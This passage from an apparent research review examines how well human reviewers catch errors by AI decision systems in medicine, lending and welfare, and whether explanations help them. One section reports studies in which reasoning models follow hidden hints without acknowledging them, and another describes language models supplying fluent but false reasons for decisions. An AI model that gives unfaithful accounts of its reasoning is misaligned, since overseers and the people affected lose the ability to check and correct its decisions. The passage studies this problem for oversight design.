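A smaller eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review does include that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The study is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because it had only ten readers and its cases were chosen to contain many errors. Still, it is relevant to any system that escalates only doubtful cases, because a reviewer who opens an unflagged claim may look less carefully than she would have without the system.

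### Noticing that a system has got worse

In all these experiments, people faced occasional errors from a system that supposedly stayed the same throughout. To catch ethical drift, a reviewer has to notice that a system no longer deserves the trust it once did. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November.

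The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, each with an AI's recommendation. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

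Schlicker and colleagues describe the participants as physicians, but 18 of the 48 (37.5%) were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who are licensed to practise under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers found no effect of experience on the results, though the sample could easily have been too small to detect one.

As the AI became less accurate, the participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Half of them had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so neither harder recordings nor tiredness explains the fall. On the first ten recordings, the participants' final answers were less accurate than the AI alone. After that, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than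 unaided judgment, so participants were correcting some of the AI's errors and adopting others.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

A rough calculation suggests how visible the decline was. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time unaided, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. With two possible answers, she will disagree with the AI whenever exactly one of them is wrong. On average, that is 2.6 of the first ten recordings, 4.4 of the second ten, 5 of the third ten and 8 of the last ten. Two extra disagreements are too few to draw a conclusion from, but eight out of ten should be noticeable, and most participants still reported nothing. A participant who realised that the AI was always wrong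 in the last ten could have scored 100% on them by choosing the opposite of each recommendation.

Part of the explanation may be that participants came to doubt their own judgment. Among those who judged first, confidence in their initial answers fell over the experiment, although the answers did not become less accurate. This confidence also began to fall before trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to assume the mistake was theirs when they disagreed with it. The procedure did not include giving them the right answer after each recording, so they had no other way to tell who was right.

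Judging first brought no overall benefit, although the researchers had expected it to protect people by making them think before the AI could influence them. On the last ten recordings, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Whenever participants changed their answer to follow the AI on those ten, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. With 24 people in each group, the lower accuracy of those who judged first might not recur in another sample, but the experiment gives no reason to think that an independent first judgment is enough when people can change it afterwards.

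The participants' first judgments contained evidence of the decline, though the participants mostly missed it. Under the same assumptions as before, 24 participants would together disagree with the AI about 62 times in the first 240 judgments and about 106 times in the next 240, so anyone counting the disagreements would have seen the increase. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and suppliers, which can monitor results across many patients, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor under time pressure.

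Experience with the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supports this. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so it is very hard for them to judge how a tool performs overall.

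The heart-sound experiment may not predict how quickly people would notice real drift. The AI's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points between one recording and the next, always in the same order and within one sitting. A sharp fall should be easier to notice than a slow one, which suggests that the experiment made the decline easier to spot. But reviewers had only ten recordings at each accuracy level, whereas a caseworker who sees the same kind of claim for months has far longer to form an impression. The AI's total failure also coincided with the mismatched displays, so we can't tell which affected people more in the last ten recordings.

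### Reviewing a system that discriminates

Unfairness can be even harder to see than inaccuracy, because each decision may look reasonable by itself. To test whether professionals would counteract a system that discriminates, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

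The applicants were also real people, 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for the adding task or to lend to, and earned more if an applicant they chose did well. About a third had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers showed this last group how much weight the AI gave to each characteristic and warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

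Even when an AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Still, the discriminatory AI led them to favour men over women, whereas professionals without an AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI, the tendency to favour women disappeared. Italian applicants also fared worse under the discriminatory AI.

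These reviewers went against clear advice nearly half the time, but they did not aim their overrides at the discrimination. An operator who looked only at the override rate would have thought them impressively independent. People can reject much of a system's advice and still let its bias through, because a small push in the same direction on every decision adds up.

The reviewers were also biased. Before choosing, they had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices equally whether they had the fair AI, the discriminatory AI or no AI. This was somewhat reassuring, because Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that a fair AI might let prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. But it also means human review did not filter out either source of bias. The fair AI reduced gender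 bias but not nationality bias, even though it ignored both gender and nationality.

Financial incentives may have discouraged participants from overriding the discriminatory AI. The discriminatory AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one, and most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. A manager with targets to meet could face the same incentive. In interviews, some of the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 volunteers took part in this stage, so their answers offer only a tentative explanation of the result. The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

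### Person and machine against either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a fairly large effect), but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.23 standard deviations (a small effect).

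The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was worse than accepting every answer the AI gave.

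Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Most of the experiments could not test this, but the idea fits the heart-sound results. If they are right, then as an AI improves and overtakes its reviewers on more tasks, their corrections will be more likely to lower its accuracy. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and current models are much stronger. Medical Economics reports that an essay in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 concluded that autonomous AI may come to outperform doctors working with AI in at least some areas of care.

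But reviewers may also be worth having as insurance against a breakdown. Schlicker and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the tradeoff. Participants were about 9 percentage points less accurate than the AI when it was 90% accurate, but 58 points more accurate when it was always wrong. If those were the only two conditions, having a person decide would raise overall accuracy only if the AI failed completely more than about 13% of the time, which no sensible operator would allow.

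The argument for insurance therefore needs further support. The errors people catch might be much more serious than those they introduce. A reviewer might also notice the breakdown and have the system stopped, which would prevent far more harm than correcting cases one at a time, but most of the participants did not notice it.

### Checking answers beyond the reviewer's knowledge

Reviewers are also at a disadvantage when the AI has more knowledge of the subject than they do. Methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system are called scalable oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on simple versions of this in *Confirmation bias*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference on artificial intelligence.

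The first experiment had 192 participants from an online panel. Each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then spent about seven minutes per question querying GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%.

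The model's direct answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of those cases, which gives a catch rate of 37.5%. That rate overstates how often people caught the error, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer from what it told them. The overall accuracy implies that people also failed to accept about 18% of the model's correct answers.

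With those two rates in the threshold formula for escalation, a review is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above about 32%, even when the review costs nothing. The model's average chance of error was 25%, so reviewing every answer made the results worse, although people caught more than a third of the errors.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

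Participants in the first experiment had only seven minutes and could consult only the model they were checking. The second experiment removed both limits. In it, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom earned at least $840 each for working through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI tools. Half of them also had a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

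People without the list were right 74% of the time, people with it 73%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. The group did about 1,700 hours of research, if everyone used the full 20 minutes, and was no more accurate than if it had accepted every GPT-4 answer. The list may have failed partly because it was poor. Experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to help a non-expert.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among the freelancers who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. For example, a wrong answer on contract law may contain five true statements and one false step. Someone who confirms three of the true statements may become more confident in the conclusion without having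 checked the false step.

Another ten people answered the questions using web search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, practically the same as those who saw the answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, though another two scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer first does harm. Still, answers known to be right most of the time gave surprisingly little advantage to people who were willing to do the research.

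Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would get more of these questions right, but their remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to find. Many successful participants caught GPT-3.5 by looking for contradictions. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would be ineffective against a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The planted errors in these experiments were far more common than errors in most working systems. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases in the mammography study and in a quarter of Recchia and colleagues' questions. In the invented council's system, where 2% of decisions are normally wrong, a reviewer might approve dozens of sound claims between errors. Bainbridge's work on vigilance suggests that people would then pay less attention. But a reviewer who has seen few errors may also wrongly change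 fewer sound decisions. None of these experiments varied only the error rate, so they don't show whether reviewers in an office would catch the same share of errors.

Reviewers in laboratory experiments also have less information than reviewers at work. The council's reviewer could ring a claimant to check his earnings, but the participants who listened to heart sounds could not examine the patient or read the notes. An experiment that gives people only the machine's inputs leaves out one of the main reasons for involving them, which is that they can find out something new. Working conditions may reduce this advantage. Goulas and colleagues expect that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers either rely more on an AI or judge more independently.

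Another difference is that people in experiments usually have little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback. On average, a person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone in experiments with feedback, and slightly worse in those without, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those ten papers might explain the contrast.

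Berger and colleagues argue that the literature therefore underestimates what people and AI can do together. That is plausible for jobs in which people soon learn whether a decision was right. It may not apply much to a benefits office, where laboratory conditions may be close to real ones because a reviewer who approves a wrong award may never hear about it.

The best evidence that review with AI can work in practice comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, described by Sánchez. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading of their mammograms or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which would have revealed missed cases, were no more common with AI. Any mistakes the AI led radiologists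 to make did not outweigh the cancers it helped to find. However, the trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors, or what they would have done if it had begun to fail.

An experiment that lasts an hour also cannot show how years of working with AI affect a reviewer's skill. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence, from four endoscopy centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall. If the doctors did lose some of their skill, as Bainbridge would have predicted,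 it happened within three months.

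## Do plain-language decision reports help people check a decision?

In many of these experiments, people had little to check the machine's answer against. Organisations hope that a decision report will help by giving the reasons along with the answer. But a report usually has several kinds of reader, and what helps one may be useless to another.

A reviewer often has only minutes to find errors, so she needs the facts the system relied on and a quick way to compare them with the evidence. The person affected has to decide whether to appeal. He knows his own circumstances better than any reviewer but may not know how the system works. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that a patient's version explain in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and any effect it has on the patient's choices. An auditor looks for patterns across thousands of decisions,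 so she needs every report to record the same items in the same form, including the version of the system that made the decision.

### Four ways to explain one refusal

Suppose a lender uses a points system for £5,000 loans. Every applicant starts with 100 points and gains 2 for each £100 of monthly income. They lose 5 for each £100 of monthly debt repayments and 15 for each payment missed in the past year. The lender offers the loan to anyone with 100 points or more. One applicant earns £2,100 a month, repays £400 and has two missed payments from the past year on his credit record. He scores 100 + 42 − 20 − 30 = 92, so the lender refuses him.

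The simplest explanation is a reason code, a stock phrase for each factor in a decision. A lender's software picks the factor that counted most against the applicant and prints, for example, "missed payments in the past 12 months". Reason codes are consistent and an auditor can count them, but the applicant can't tell from this one which payments he is supposed to have missed.

A feature attribution shows how much each factor contributed, compared with some reference case. If the lender's average applicant scores 134, this one scores 42 points lower: 27 because of missed payments, 10 because of income and 5 because of debt repayments. If the lender instead compares him only with people who have also missed two payments and are otherwise average, missed payments contribute nothing and income becomes the main reason. Both calculations are correct, so an attribution means little unless the report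 also gives the reference case.

Attributions are exact for a points system this simple. For complex models, methods such as SHAP estimate them by averaging a factor's effect over many combinations of the others. For images, software often draws a heat map over the regions that most influenced the result. According to the review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, some of these maps are noisy and can change substantially when the image changes slightly. Others highlight a region too broad to be of much use.

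A designer might instead approximate a complex model with a few simple rules. Physicians unanimously objected to this in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, a design study for a tool that advises on ventilator settings. They feared that less expert colleagues would learn incorrect rules from it, and two called the effect "false security". *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* describes a similar criticism of after-the-fact explanations in general, that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly where such models are available. The lender's points system would be one such model.

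A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the decision. This applicant would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two (107 points), with an income of £2,500 (100 points) or with debt repayments of £240 (100 points). All three are true, but it matters which one the lender reports. If one of the missed payments is a mistake in his credit record, only the first would lead him to it, while the second would lead him to look for a better-paid job.

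Finally, a language model can write the account. The lender might give it the attributions and counterfactuals to put into plain English, or just the application and the outcome. If a language model made the decision, the lender might ask it for its reasons. These accounts are usually the easiest to read, but that isn't evidence that they give the real reasons for the decision.

### Two letters about the same loan

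A good letter to the applicant might read:

> We have refused your application for a £5,000 loan. Our automated system gave it 92 points, and we lend at 100 or more. You lost 30 points for two missed payments on your credit record: a phone bill due on 14 March and a credit card bill due on 2 June. We used a monthly income of £2,100, from your October payslip, and monthly debt repayments of £400. With one missed payment instead of two, you would have had 107 points and we would have offered you the loan. If any of this is wrong, you can send us evidence by 3 December, and a loan officer who can change the decision will look at it.

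The lender could also have sent this:

> Thank you for your application. Our advanced system carefully considered your full financial picture, including your credit history, income and existing commitments. Unfortunately, your profile does not currently meet our responsible lending criteria. We know this is disappointing, but we are committed to fair and balanced decisions. Building a stronger credit profile over time may improve your chances in future.

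Suppose the applicant paid the June credit card bill on time, but the card company mistakenly reported it as missed. The good letter gives him a date to look up in his bank statement. If he received the other letter, he would have nothing to look up and might well conclude that he needs a "stronger credit profile".

| Claim | Can the applicant check it? | Can a reviewer check it? | Can an auditor check it? |
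|---|---|---|---|
| He missed a card payment due on 2 June | Yes, from his bank statement | Only that the credit record shows it, unless she contacts the card company | Yes, by sampling records to see how many are wrong |
| His income is £2,100 a month | Yes | Yes, from the payslip | Yes |
| He scored 92, and would have scored 107 with one missed payment | No | Yes, by recalculating | Yes, across many cases |
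| The system considered his "full financial picture" | No | No, because the phrase has no definite meaning | No |
| The lender makes "fair and balanced decisions" | No | No, not from one file | Partly, by comparing groups |

An easy way to test a letter is to check whether the lender could send it unchanged to another refused applicant. The second letter could go to all of them. Even with the good letter, the applicant has to take some claims on trust because he can't recalculate the score, so the lender needs a reviewer who can.

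### Why a fluent account may leave out the real reason

A letter can be specific and still mislead. Suppose the lender gives a language model the application and the outcome but not the points, and the model writes, "We refused your application because you have been in your job for only four months." The applicant accepts this reason because he has been in his job for four months, but the points system ignores time in a job. Without the points, the model supplied a reason that lenders often give. A reviewer who checked only how long he had been in his job would approve the letter. She could discover the problem by changing four months to four years and recalculating the score, which would still be 92.

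*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a skin-diagnosis tool with a similar design. One model made the diagnosis and a separate language model, GPT-4V, explained it. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V still tended to justify it. In one case, the first model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The explanation noted that the mole's two halves did not match, a standard warning sign. Someone without medical training would have had little reason to doubt this explanation.

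A model's explanation of its own decision can leave out what influenced it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2023 study which showed that language models could follow such biases without acknowledging them. In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and found that they acknowledged some kinds of hint as rarely as 25% of the time.

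More recent tests examine a model's working separately from the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword search that found references to the hint in 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the answers. A lender that wrote its letters from the answers alone would therefore omit much of what the model wrote about its reasons. However, a keyword search can overstate faithfulness, because the text may mention a hint without stating that the model followed it.

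It is also hard to measure how faithful the working is. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automated judges to assess reasoning models from several families. One judge, a Claude Sonnet model, rated 69.7% of the cases faithful, and the other, which combined text patterns with another model, rated 82.6% faithful. They differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A single figure for a model's faithfulness therefore depends heavily on the judge used.

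In every model family, the models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. This is worrying for decision reports because if a branch manager had written "seems unreliable to me" on the loan file, the remark could sway the model and never appear in the letter. The lender should keep the working for auditors but can't assume it is complete. This doubt is also a reason not to show an agent's own account to an automated reviewer.

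### What explanations do to readers

Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, had three experienced doctors assess diagnoses with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations made the doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, which is an improvement only if the diagnosis is right. The doctors also found potential errors in 5% to 30% of the model's outputs.

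Xu and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Each member of the public judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without it. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's diagnosis and confidence either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation.

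| What people saw with the AI's diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| An explanation by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right, and the language model's explanations did so most. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, they raise people's average accuracy when

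4.8 × *a* > 6.5 × (1 − *a*),

that is, when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in this experiment was right 83% of the time, so the explanations helped on average. But they did so by making people less independent. In the terms of the threshold formula, they lowered both the false alarm rate and the catch rate. If higher average accuracy were all an organisation wanted, it could have let the AI decide alone, since people with its help were right only 76% of the time.

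Medical students reacted in much the same way. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 students in China to choose medication in 15 cases, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. They revised their beliefs as if explained advice was 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong, so they could barely tell right advice from wrong advice.

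In this experiment, wrong explanations did more harm when the advice stated probabilities, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A". They reduced performance by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 when the advice named a single medication. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities create doubt, which the explanation then resolves wrongly. General warnings are not a dependable remedy either. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes failed in a randomised trial with medical students (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*).

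### Do experts resist bad explanations?

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study had the harder task of naming the condition in each photograph without a list of options. Wrong AI diagnoses had almost no effect on their accuracy, with or without an explanation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, reasoning that a physician compares the explanation with what she already knows, whereas someone without medical training uses it to form an opinion.

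This may be true, but the physicians' accuracy could hardly have fallen. Without the AI, they named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time, so even complete trust in a wrong diagnosis would have lowered their accuracy little. To account for the task's difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave it to 320 medical students too, and found more students than physicians who deferred to the AI. But they counted people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was also right. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both of two photographs that the AI got wrong, and could easily count as deferential. The measure partly reflects how much people know, so it is weak evidence of how willing they are to resist the AI.

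The physicians gained most from a diagnosis without an explanation, as Zewe notes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but its advantage over an explained diagnosis could be due to chance. They also deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment, especially if a language model had explained the suggestion. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports both benefits and risks for physicians.

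Competence did not protect students from being misled in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. Explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 12.4 points among the more able students who were suitably unsure of themselves, well above the average drop. Because all the participants were students, the result is weak evidence about experienced doctors, but it is a reason not to assume that a careful, modest reviewer will be safe from misleading explanations.

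At the other extreme, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested beginners in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer 25 exam-style questions with no explanation, a correct one or a misleading one. Accuracy was 21% with no explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one, according to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026). Both kinds of explanation raised the students' confidence by about the same amount. Students given misleading explanations were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

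The lack of benefit from correct explanations is puzzling. In the misleading group, about 64% of all answers, and 70% of the wrong ones, were the answer the explanation argued for. If the correct explanations had argued for the right answer just as directly and persuasively, far more than 23% of answers should have been right, so the two sets of explanations may have differed in more than accuracy. In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out another limitation, that taking a test alone is unlike learning on a ward under supervision. The trial shows that bad explanations can mislead beginners, but it is poor evidence that good ones can't help them.

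### The radiology trial

The most favourable recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 101 experienced American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others got GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

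Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The details of the trial do not support this conclusion well. Seeing GPT-4's reasoning did not help radiologists reject more of its wrong answers. They followed wrong answers 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. The group that saw the reasoning did better partly because it received better advice: GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. That group was also somewhat more likely to follow correct advice.

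Spitzer and colleagues tried to control for the difference in the quality of the advice in two ways. Reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But they found no significant benefit from reasoning when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 gave reasoning with a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases, so the trial could not have precisely measured the effect of reasoning on catching errors.

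The list of five diagnoses was clearly worse. When the first diagnosis listed was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete and stops people from thinking of others. A reviewer whose screen ranks the five most likely reasons for a claimant's missing income might make the same mistake.

Two other studies also found that explanations helped. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that an AI's recommended doses barely improved clinicians' accuracy unless reasonable explanations came with them, perhaps because doctors were unwilling to follow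 advice without seeing the reasons for it. Both gains could have arisen simply because clinicians followed good AI advice more often, which is valuable in a clinic but does not make them better at checking that advice.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people check when checking is worth the effort, and don't inevitably trust explanations blindly. They argue that many explanations take about as much effort to check as doing the task itself.

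In one study, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. If the suggested exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall. On small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions equally often with and without the route. On large mazes, where finding the way out alone took much longer, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In further experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to read, or when they earned more for a correct answer.

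Chow's rule, applied to the reader's own effort, can connect this with the newer results. Let *q* be the reader's own estimate of the chance that a decision is wrong, *L* the effort she would spend to avoid letting an error through, and *v* the effort of checking. She checks when

*q* × *L* > *v*.

Suppose a loan officer thinks one refusal in 20 is wrong and would spend 100 minutes to prevent a wrong one. Checking a refusal is then worth up to five minutes of her time. If she has to reread the whole application, which takes 20 minutes, she will accept the refusal without checking. The good letter identifies the two payments and the payslip she needs to look at, which cuts the check to three minutes, so she does it. But an explanation can also make the decision seem sounder. If she comes to think that only one refusal in 50 is wrong after reading it, checking is worth only two minutes and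 she will skip even the short check.

An explanation can therefore make a decision easier to check, but it can also make people less suspicious and so less likely to check. In the maze experiments, the highlighted route made checking much easier, since anyone could see a line crossing a wall. A language model's account of a skin photograph gives someone without medical training almost no help with checking, so it can only persuade them. The radiologists could check GPT-4's reasoning only by interpreting the scan, which was already their task. The reasoning made little difference to how often they accepted wrong advice, which is consistent with this theory.

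Some of the newer results fit less well. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people who saw similar images lost more accuracy when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its diagnosis. Xu and colleagues still recommend showing the public similar images instead of fluent explanations, because comparing images takes active effort. But when the diagnosis is wrong, images that the software chose to match it may just make it more convincing. The harm from stated probabilities in Khanna and colleagues' experiment is also unexpected, since seeing a 30% chance of another answer ought to make people more suspicious.

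In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation closer to the highlighted route. They asked 56 people with clinical training to decide whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The AI's recommendation was wrong for six of the 24 X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that told them where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis, confidence score or heat map.

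When the AI was wrong, people who had the card available looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray more often, and spent longer looking at the X-ray. A decision report should make a reviewer do this. But the study mainly measured eye movements, and someone who looks at an X-ray for longer may still misread it. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, a list of things to look up did not make the freelancers more accurate.

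### Appeals and audits

None of these experiments tested whether people would appeal against a decision about themselves. The nearest evidence, from members of the public in the dermatology study, suggests that a persuasive explanation of a wrong refusal would discourage appeals. According to Zewe, these participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The letter about the applicant's "full financial picture" might therefore benefit the lender by discouraging an appeal.

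But people who get a refusal often have their own records, which the participants lacked. The loan applicant is the only person who can easily tell that he paid his card bill on 2 June. His letter should give the facts the system used, with their dates and sources, before any reasoning. It should also put the counterfactual he can check most easily before the one that would take him longest to act on.

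An auditor could test whether such letters are faithful by taking 200 refusals, removing the stated main reason from each application and running the system again. For this applicant, she would set the missed payments to zero, and his score would rise from 92 to 122. If the letter had given his four months in the job as the main reason, changing that would leave the score at 92, showing that it had not affected the score. She should compare scores as well as decisions, because an applicant with several problems might still be refused without the main one. A language model that decides without a score may give different answers on different runs, so she would have to repeat each test several times and compare how often it refuses.

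This works only if the lender has kept the original inputs and can still run the version of the system that made the decision. If the system runs on a rented model that the supplier has since replaced, the auditor can test the new model's reasons but not the ones the applicant received.

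## What records show about human review in courts, welfare offices, insurance and content moderation

In a working office, unlike in an experiment, usually nobody knows which decisions were wrong. Researchers therefore have to rely on what the office happened to record: how often staff changed the machine's result, how long they spent on each case, how many people appealed, and what happened afterwards. These records come from reviewers doing their actual jobs, but they are easy to misread.

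### Three offices with the same override rate

If *e* is again the share of machine decisions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the override rate is

*c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*).

Very different values of *e*, *c* and *f* can produce the same result. Suppose three offices each review 1,000 machine decisions and change ten of them, an override rate of 1%.

| Office | Wrong decisions by the machine | Wrong decisions corrected | Sound decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
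|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
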